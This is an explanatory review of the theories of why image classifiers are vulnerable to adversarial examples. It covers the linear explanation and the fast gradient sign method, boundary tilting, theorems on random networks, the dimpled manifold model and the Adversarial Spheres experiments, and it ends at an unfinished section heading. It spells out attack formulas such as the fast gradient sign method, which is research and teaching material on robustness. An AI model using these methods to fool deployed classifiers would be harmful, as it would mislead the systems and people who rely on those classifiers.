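# Why adversarial examples exist: linearity, boundary tilting and high-dimensional geometry

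## What adversarial examples are, and the linear explanation of 2014

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier mislabels it. In the standard case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly labels the altered version an ostrich. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about why this is possible, and most of the disagreement is about geometry.

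An image is a list of n numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), so it is a point in n-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where the label changes is its decision boundary. Natural images lie on or near a thin, lower-dimensional set called the data manifold, and almost every other point looks like static. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change allowed to an image, measured by either the max norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, or the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance. Attackers usually work from the gradient, which lists how fast a network's output, or its loss (the penalty that training reduces), changes with each pixel.

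Three datasets come up repeatedly. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits (n = 784), CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes (n = 3,072), and ImageNet contains photographs that networks commonly process as 224×224 colour images (n = 150,528). The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns.

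Any explanation has to cover why tiny perturbations fool networks that otherwise make few mistakes, why random noise of the same size does almost nothing, and why adversarial examples transfer (those made against one network often fool another). According to the features account, a rival to all the explanations below, networks use patterns that predict the label but are so fragile that a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

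### The guess of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the first systematic search for adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried, in every network. One of their MNIST networks got 1.64% of test digits wrong, but a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to reduce its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 on the same digits caused no errors.

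To measure transfer, researchers split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network fooled the second on 5.9% of test digits, compared with a 2.4% error rate under noise of similar size. When the same perturbations were scaled up to size 0.1, they fooled the second network on 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for noise.

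Szegedy and colleagues guessed that misclassified inputs form "pockets" so improbable that a test set never hits one, yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near every image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned this analogy into a classifier that sorts irrational numbers correctly into positive and negative, but sorts rational numbers the wrong way round. A real number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier is practically certain to label it correctly, even though every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

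The 2013 results already included a case that was hard to explain by the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, the suggested cause of adversarial examples. A plain linear classifier, which has flat boundaries and no room for pockets of misclassified inputs, was fooled by perturbations of size 0.062, about the same size as those that fooled the deeper network.

### Many small changes that add up

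Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the linear case as the model for all the others. A linear classifier scores an image x by a weighted sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Add a perturbation η in which no entry exceeds ε, and the score becomes w·x + w·η. The attacker can choose each entry separately, so the best choice is +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

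η = ε·sign(w), which gives w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The max norm of η is still ε however many pixels there are, but the shift in the score grows with n. Thousands of invisible changes all push the same way.

The same argument explains, with no further assumption, why random noise is harmless. Its signs match those of the weights about half the time, so the contributions mostly cancel and the expected shift is zero. If the weights have similar sizes, a typical shift from random ±ε noise is about εm√n. This is smaller than the shift from a deliberate perturbation by a factor of √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit.

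A deep network is not a weighted sum. The claim of Goodfellow and colleagues was that it behaves enough like one near any given input, because designers pick components for their near-linear behaviour, which makes training easier. The ReLU, for instance, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. If the claim is right, the gradient of the loss J can stand in for w. To first order J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x), and the same choice of signs makes the right-hand side as large as possible:

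η = ε·sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, where the 2013 search needed a long optimisation for each image.

Their main evidence was that such a crude attack works at all. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a change that is visible but leaves the digits readable, the attack drove a softmax model (a linear classifier with one weighted sum per digit) to 99.9% error. A maxout network reached 89.4% error, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error to 17.9%, but this was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it doesn't show how well the network resists stronger attacks. Training on random noise of the same max norm left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, as one would expect if random perturbations mostly cancel.

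"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets. It starts from a handwritten 4, moves steadily along the sign direction, and plots the network's score for each digit against ε. The scores change in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persist across a wide, unbroken range of ε. The plot covers only one image and one direction, but finely scattered pockets should not produce this pattern.

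If the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point, adversarial examples should transfer between networks, because networks that learn similar weights from similar data are vulnerable in similar directions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues fed adversarial examples made against the maxout network to the softmax model and to an RBF network, whose units respond only near a fixed centre and which is therefore far from linear. When the maxout network and the softmax model both erred, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports the linear view, but the 54.3% is harder to explain, since with nine wrong digits to choose from, chance agreement would be about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues took similar agreement between the RBF network and the softmax model as a sign that the RBF network is partly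 linear. It could also mean that some digits resemble each other, in which case any two classifiers would tend to agree on their mistakes.

### Does the effect grow with dimension?

Tanay and Griffin found the central step unconvincing. They pointed out that the shift w·η grows with n, but so does the score w·x that it has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the ratio of the shift to the score does not depend on n.

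They checked this on MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28×28 to 200×200 by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier that seeks the widest margin between two classes) to tell the two digits apart at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the test digits required an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible with more than fifty times as many inputs.

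Whether the objection holds in general depends on how the weights line up with the images. Suppose each weight has the same sign as the difference between the two classes at that pixel, and the classes differ there by δ on average. Moving from a typical 7 to a typical 3 then changes the score by about mnδ, while the attack changes it by mnε. The ratio of the attack's change to the class difference is ε/δ, which does not depend on n, so a successful attack must undo a good part of the visible difference between the digits. This happened in the 200×200 test, where the weights at both sizes looked like the average 3 minus the average 7.

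Now suppose instead that the weights are ±m with signs unrelated to the image. The terms of w·x largely cancel, just as random noise did above, and the score has a typical size of only mp√n, where p is the typical (root-mean-square) pixel value. The attacker chooses signs to match the weights, so the attack suffers no cancellation and still contributes εmn. The ratio is

εmn / (mp√n) = ε√n / p.

Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 in their ImageNet demonstration. With p = 0.5, the ratio is about 0.4 for an MNIST-sized input (n = 784) and about 5.4 for an ImageNet-sized one (n = 150,528). It passes 1 at roughly n = 5,100. The objection therefore refutes the claim that high dimension alone makes a linear classifier vulnerable, but the argument still holds for classifiers whose weights are mostly unrelated to the input image.

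Untrained networks are of this kind. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, observed that starting weights are usually random with a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps signals from growing or fading between layers. The attack then shifts the output by about ε·n·(1/√n) = ε√n, whereas the 2014 argument predicted a shift proportional to n. They proved that the √n rate holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional, almost regardless of architecture.

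### Theorems about random networks

With random weights, the same arithmetic in the ℓ2 norm predicts that a move of about 1/√n of the image's length will flip the label. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| divided by the length of w, which comes to about p, while the image has length p√n. For an ImageNet-sized input, the move is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the image's length. Theorists have since proved this prediction in increasing generality.

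Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this up to logarithmic factors for fully connected random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient continuously. Bubeck and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough in two-layer networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the gradient-step result to deeper fully connected networks and dropped the restrictions on width.

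Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that close adversarial examples exist in them, but the proof gives no method of finding any. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. For inputs whose entries are mostly not close to zero, the step has relative length of order 1/√n. This is essentially the shortest possible, because flipping even a single random weighted sum takes a step of that order.

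Their proof has much the same outline as the 2014 argument, but they prove that the gradient stays nearly constant, which Goodfellow and his co-authors had to assume. They show that, with high probability, the output at the starting input is no larger than some constant a, and that the gradient there has length at least some constant C. They then show that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance 2a/C. The slope is therefore always at least 2C/3, and following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

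The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The weights must be independent Gaussian draws at the standard starting scale, the number of layers is fixed, and widths may not grow much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be twice differentiable, which allows smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself (the two authors conjecture that similar ideas would cover it). Most importantly, the network is untrained. It has not learned any correct answers, so "adversarial" means only that a small step flips an arbitrary label. The results on trained networks that Daniely cites concern networks of depth two. For deeper networks, how much of the random network's behaviour survives training is a question for experiments.

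### Measurements on trained networks

Much of the linear explanation's claim about dimension holds up. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a separate convolutional network at each size. Accuracy did not change, but the size of the gradient grew in proportion to √n even after training, and vulnerability rose with it. Neither copying pixels nor interpolating digits adds information, so the contrast with the linear support vector machine is probably due to the weights that each kind of model learns. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on n and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

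Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues published a larger test, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, in June 2026. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell about 6-fold between the smallest and largest images on a food dataset, and more than 20-fold on a task of identifying which AI generator had made a picture. The number of inputs rises 39-fold over that range. Random-sign weights would imply a 39-fold fall and perfectly aligned weights would imply none, so these networks are in between. However, for one undefended network on the generator task, the fall was about 130-fold, well above the 39-fold prediction. The researchers do not settle whether the cause is the geometry of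 the data or the architecture of the networks.

Evidence on local linearity is more mixed. A ReLU network is exactly linear inside each of many small regions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, wrote an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one region into the next. They found many crossings between an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart, which would share a region if the 2014 premise held strictly. There were also more crossings than along random directions. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76. Crossings matter little if neighbouring regions have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way, and found an average discrepancy of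 over 250%.

They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. On this evidence, the strict version of that assumption is false. But the additive argument needs only a weaker version, in which the slope in the direction of attack stays high on average. That can remain true even when the gradient's other components change a great deal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, for attacks that moved each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several different ways. That would be surprising if the vulnerability came mainly from bends in the function.

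Robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, which further complicates the linear explanation. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained for robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss around the data. Penalising curvature directly gave robustness on a par with adversarial training, which suggests that low curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a by-product. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained networks to keep the loss close to linear near each image. On ImageNet they reached 47% robust accuracy (the share of test images still labelled correctly under a strong attack) at a max norm of 4/255, a record at the time.

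Researchers still use the idea. *SORA* (2026) includes in its comparisons a 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues that takes two random points near an image and penalises departures of the loss from a straight line between them. The penalty counters a known failure of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks to save computation, in which the network abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

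This result is compatible with the formula in the 2014 paper, even though the paper described networks as too linear and led people to expect more resistance from non-linear models. The formula gives the damage as εmn, the perturbation size times the summed size of the slopes, so a perfectly linear function with small slopes is safe. A penalty on curvature rules out a loss that is flat at the image and steep a short distance away, a shape that defeats gradient-based attacks while leaving the adversarial examples in place. So "too steep" seems a better diagnosis than "too linear", at least for the networks in these experiments. But εmn takes the weights as given, so the argument doesn't explain why training should leave a network so steep in directions that have little to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

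## Boundary tilting (2016): a decision boundary that lies close to the data

Besides their point about dimension, Tanay and Griffin had two other objections to the linear explanation. One was that if linear behaviour were enough to cause adversarial examples, every linear classifier would have them, and they built one that doesn't. They made 100×100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other, then trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images from each class. It classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and roughly equal on the right, so the most efficient attack on an image from the black class turns the black half grey and then white. By the time the label changes, a person would also be unsure which class the image belongs to.

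Their other objection is that even when a linear model has adversarial examples, it may not have them for the same reason as a deep network. Fooling a linear classifier on MNIST 3s and 7s takes a visible change, which looks roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network, on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise.

### How a boundary tilts

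The alternative explanation, boundary tilting, starts from the thinness of the data manifold. The data are like points on a sheet of paper in the middle of a room, and the decision boundary is like a flat wall that cuts the sheet along the line between two classes. Accuracy depends only on where the wall meets the sheet, and the wall can lean until it almost lies against the paper without moving that line. Every point on the sheet then has the wall just above or below it. A random push still rarely reaches the wall, because in thousands of dimensions only a tiny part of the push is directed towards it.

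Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers. Their baseline is the nearest centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose mean is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. They define the mirror image of an input as its reflection through the decision boundary, which is the nearest input with the opposite score. By their strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples only if reflecting each class gives exactly the other class. This condition holds in the black-and-white toy problem. Only the nearest centroid classifier can meet it, and on most data even that classifier does not.

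To measure how badly a classifier fails, they reflect the mean of one class and compare two distances:

strength = arctan(distance from the reflected mean to the other class's mean / distance from the original mean to its reflection).

Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, the means are 2a apart, and the weight vector makes an angle δ, called the deviation angle, with the line joining them. The numerator is then 2a·sin δ and the denominator is 2a·cos δ, so the strength is δ. At 0°, the attacker has to turn an average 3 into an average 7, while near 90° a tiny change is enough to move an average 3 across the boundary.

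A large deviation angle need not cost accuracy. Take data with variance 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another, both normally distributed, and lean the boundary towards the second direction from an angle of 9° to one of 81°. The share of labels that change is

(1/π)·[arctan(10⁻³·tan 81°) − arctan(10⁻³·tan 9°)] ≈ 0.2%.

An input at distance u from the boundary's crossing line, measured along the data, is about u·cos θ from the boundary itself. The tilt therefore multiplies distances by cos 81°/cos 9° ≈ 0.16, or about a sixth. By the same formulas, tilting further, to 89°, would divide the original distances by about 57 and change 1.8% of labels. The boundary starts to cut through the data when it gets much closer than the data's own spread in the tilting direction, here 0.001.

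Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples into three types by how far the boundary has tilted. Type 0 affects the nearest centroid classifier. Type 1 affects classifiers tilted no further from it than the highest accuracy requires, so avoiding these adversarial examples would mean losing accuracy. Type 2 affects classifiers tilted beyond that angle, where some other classifier would be at least as accurate and less vulnerable.

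### Regularisation and the angle

The deviation angle depended on regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the MNIST 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the angle rose from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest in the middle of the range. At the weak end, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The weights there looked like random noise and were concentrated in directions where the digits vary little.

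The toy problem showed the same effect more clearly. In it, 5% of the images were replaced with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new data. With regularisation, the angle stayed near 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every noisy training image and tilted to about 87°. Although the classifier was still linear, its adversarial examples now looked like GoogLeNet's, with barely visible, noise-like perturbations.

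Based on this resemblance, they hypothesize that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2 and come from overfitting through some non-linear version of tilting.

One of the paper's experiments fits the overfitting explanation poorly. Rescaling each pixel to the same variance before training, a routine step, produced an angle of 0.95 of a right angle even with the regularisation tuned for accuracy. Whitening, which rescales every direction of variation in the data to the same variance, produced an angle indistinguishable from 90°. Both steps magnify directions in which the data barely vary, so a penalty on the rescaled weights no longer discourages tilting. But both classifiers were also slightly more accurate on test digits than those trained on raw pixels, whereas overfitting usually lowers accuracy on new data.

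### Can overfitting explain transfer?

Few studies have tested boundary tilting directly on neural networks. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and found no conclusive effect on accuracy under attack. They meant this as a test of linearity, and it is at most weak evidence against tilting, because Tanay and Griffin had already warned that penalties fail unless they apply in pixel space.

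Transfer is a bigger problem for the overfitting explanation. Overfitting means fitting the accidents of one training set, so two networks trained on different images should fit different accidents. Yet the 2013 experiments found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Zack M. Davis similarly notes in his essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network just has its own quirks on unfamiliar inputs.

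*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the features account, provides the best evidence against a pure overfitting account. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until a standard network gave it a randomly chosen label, and then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. A new network trained on it still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the first network, training on them could not have helped the second network classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a similar set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set.

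*Discussion and Author Responses*, a follow-up to the paper, doesn't rule out overfitting as an additional cause. It acknowledges that theorists have proved overfitting can produce adversarial examples, and it cites Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and showed that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

However, tilting does not require overfitting. Suppose two class means sit at +1 and −1 in one direction, where the standard deviation is 1, and at +0.01 and −0.01 in another, where it is 0.01. The two directions are equally informative, but the nearest centroid classifier gives almost no weight to the second and gets 15.9% of inputs wrong. The most accurate classifier divides each difference in means by the variance (the rule in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model), which gives weights in the ratio 1 to 100 and an error rate of 7.9%. Its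 deviation angle is about 89°, and the average member of each class is 0.02 from its boundary, compared with 1 for the nearest centroid classifier. It therefore has strong adversarial examples of type 1, and these would transfer because any classifier with enough data would tilt the same way.

The geometric part of Tanay and Griffin's account is compatible with the features account, and may describe the same thing in different words. The other part looks wrong, at least in treating overfitting as the main cause.

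### Directions the data never use

Some directions carry no information, such as the corner pixels of MNIST, which are almost always black. A support vector machine gives these no weight because its weight vector is a combination of training images, and Tanay and Griffin saw no tilt along flat directions. A neural network, by contrast, starts from random weights, and each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by some combination of the training images. In a direction where every image is zero, the random starting weights remain unless weight decay shrinks them, so the trained network still has slopes there. The theorems about untrained networks are therefore somewhat relevant to trained ones, though real images vary at least slightly in most directions.

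Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, made the number of spare directions the centre of their theory. If the data manifold has k dimensions in an n-dimensional space, its codimension is n − k. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and the tube has all n dimensions even if the manifold has few. Adversarial training secures, at best, a ball of radius ε around each training image. They proved that N such balls fill at most a fraction of the tube of order

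(2π/(n − k))^(k/2) · ε^k · N / V,

where V is the manifold's k-dimensional volume. For a 10-dimensional manifold in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the first factor alone is about 4×10⁻¹⁴. Training images can cover the manifold well and still leave nearly all of the tube uncovered.

This result limits what correct labels in the balls can guarantee, but a network may still label points outside them correctly. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. Robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew. A nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly at every codimension. Extra dimensions therefore give an attacker more directions in which to perturb an input, but whether this helps depends on the classifier.

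Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that 88% of perturbations in the circles experiment at codimension 1, and 93% at codimension 500, were within 10° of perpendicular to the manifold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the perpendicular direction at codimension 1 runs straight from one circle to the other and is therefore the real difference between the classes. At codimension 500, almost every random direction is also within 10° of perpendicular.

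### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the boundary tilting account from flat boundaries to the curved ones of deep networks. They propose that training has two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves until it lies along the whole image manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on its correct side. These are easier to fit than a boundary that winds between the classes, provided the network's output changes steeply away from the manifold. Because of this steepness, every image also has an adversarial example just above or below it. On this view, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

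Their small networks behaved this way in two and three dimensions, where the boundary can be drawn. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary was already small before training. It fell further during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They compared unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to the manifold's directions or to the directions perpendicular to it. The last column below gives √(n/k), roughly the ratio one would expect if the manifold's k directions were not special.

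| Dataset | Mean ℓ2 distance, unrestricted | Off the manifold | On the manifold | On-manifold / unrestricted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

On-manifold attacks had to go four to six times as far as ordinary ones, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they made changes a person can interpret, such as colouring an aeroplane and shortening its wings when the target label was "bird". But an attack confined to a small random set of directions would also have to go much further. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where staying on the manifold increased the distance more than a random restriction would. Shamir and colleagues' own comparison with random vectors shows the same pattern, since on MNIST and ImageNet ordinary perturbations lay more along the manifold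 than a random vector would.

The approximation is also coarse. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, between 2 and 260 times the length of the perturbations. When the surface is that far from the image, it is hard to be confident about which side the image is on or how far it has moved off the surface.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric reading of the relabelling experiment. In their two-class example, the first network's boundary passes a small distance below each cat and the same distance above each picture of guacamole. The attack therefore moves the cats to just below the boundary and the guacamoles to just above it. A second network is trained only on these altered images, with the former cats labelled "guacamole" and the former guacamoles labelled "cat". To separate them, its boundary has to pass above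 the former cats and below the former guacamoles, which is roughly where the first one was. They leave transfer in general as their main open problem and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

Tilted boundaries and uncorrected slopes off the manifold cannot explain every adversarial example, because some lie on the manifold. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele found in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold but that others exist on it. They regard those on it as generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a model makes on a test set. Such errors had also appeared in a 2018 experiment with synthetic data on two concentric spheres.

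### How much of image space does a class fill?

Networks may label the vast regions around the manifold as confidently as the images on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) tries to measure those regions. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as every input to which the network assigns that label with more than 90% confidence.

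To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient towards "cat" until the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how widely the results spread. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. It equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and n if every direction varies equally. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

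For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For natural images of one class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, the estimated dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network's classes, and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network confidently classifies exponentially many images as cats that no person would.

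They use a simple model to connect dimension with vulnerability. Replace the class by a d-dimensional ellipsoid in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In their simulation with n = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is still a distance of 7, while the standard CIFAR-10 attack, with a max norm of 8/255, moves an image by at most 1.7. The model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size.

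Their main test compares 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The higher a network's robust accuracy, the lower the dimension of its classes and the further they were from random noise. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from most classes looked like noise, but a few of the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks gave recognisable horses, dogs and deer. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Salvatore and colleagues argue that their measure therefore has an advantage over explanations based on the dimension of the input space or of the data, because those dimensions are the same for fragile and robust networks.

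The method makes these numbers hard to interpret. The same formula would give a million images of uniform noise a score of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly what the standard networks scored. This is probably because a small change is enough to make a fragile network classify noise as a cat, so the samples keep the spread of the original noise. A robust network requires a much larger change, which overwrites the noise and reduces the spread. If so, the measured dimension partly reflects the distance to a confident wrong label, which is itself close to the definition of robustness.

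The comparison with photographs is uneven too, because people would still recognise a cat under a little noise of any kind. The set of images they would call cats therefore extends in every direction, unlike a collection of photographs. Even a clean correlation across 18 networks could not show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could change both. A better test would be to lower the dimension by some other means and then attack the network.

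Salvatore and colleagues see adversarial examples as a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The intended behaviour in the warmup problem is only to see what people see, yet researchers have failed to solve it in more than a decade. Ensuring good behaviour over all the texts and images that a general AI system might receive may be harder still. This comparison depends mostly on how many possible inputs there are and how few of them anyone can check, so it would hold even if the dimension estimates were far off.

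## Adversarial Spheres (2018): how rare errors can lie close to almost every input

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model trace adversarial examples to the way training shapes a decision boundary. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether a simpler explanation might be enough. Almost every classifier makes a few mistakes, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a tiny error rate might by itself put a mistake close to almost every input. The paper first appeared as *Adversarial Spheres*, and later papers often cite it by that name. Ian Goodfellow, who had proposed the linear explanation four years earlier, was a co-author.

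The argument uses two measures of a classifier's error set, which contains all the inputs it gets wrong. The first is the error rate μ, the chance that a random input falls in the set, and the second is the mean ℓ2 distance from a random input to the nearest error. Adversarial examples are surprising because both are small at once.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The exact distribution of photographs is unknown, so Gilmer and colleagues designed a task with a known data distribution. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, with half the data spread evenly over the surface of each. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Any boundary that stays between the spheres classifies every point correctly. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions.

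The attack takes up to 1,000 small steps to increase the network's loss, rescaling the point to its original length after each one. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label cannot change and it remains as likely as any other data point. Any error the attack finds is therefore on the data manifold.

The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million fresh samples, 10 million from each sphere. Yet the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

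Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how both results can hold. In a slice along random directions, the network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions chosen by the attack, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Such slices are so rare that random sampling practically never hits one.

The effect depended on dimension. Below 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, though some may have existed. At 100 dimensions the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at 500. *Distance Learner* (2022) repeated the concentric spheres test and also found adversarial examples for a standard network that made no test errors.

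The distance of 0.18 is small next to 1.25, but it is more than half the gap of 0.3 between the two classes. Perturbations that fool image classifiers, by contrast, are usually tiny compared with the distance between classes. Gilmer and colleagues chose the radius of 1.3 arbitrarily and did not study how the gap affects the result.

### A network with errors that are easy to locate

A second network was simple enough to analyse exactly. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a rotation of the axes its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

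α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1.

Here z is the rotated input and the αs depend on the learned weights. The network labels a point "inner" if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. An α above 1 means the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis, and an α below 0.59 means it sticks out through the outer one.

When trained on an unlimited supply of points, the network learned a perfect boundary. When trained on one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million random samples, but the paper's main text reports that 325 of the 500 αs were wrong. The estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

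The network can be this accurate because its errors on individual axes average out. On the inner sphere each z² averages 1/n, so for a random point the sum is close to the average of the αs. If that average is about 0.8, the αs that are too high and too low cancel out, and the label is almost always right. An attacker can break this cancellation by moving the point towards the axes where α is too high. The number of ways to be wrong on individual axes but right on average grows quickly with dimension. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that a simplified version of the network with 2,000 input dimensions could ignore 62% of them and still have an error rate of only 10⁻¹⁴.

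Ordinary training does not reliably remove these errors either. When the network started from a perfect boundary, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points can lower the average loss even if a few rare points end up on the wrong side.

### Why rare errors must be close

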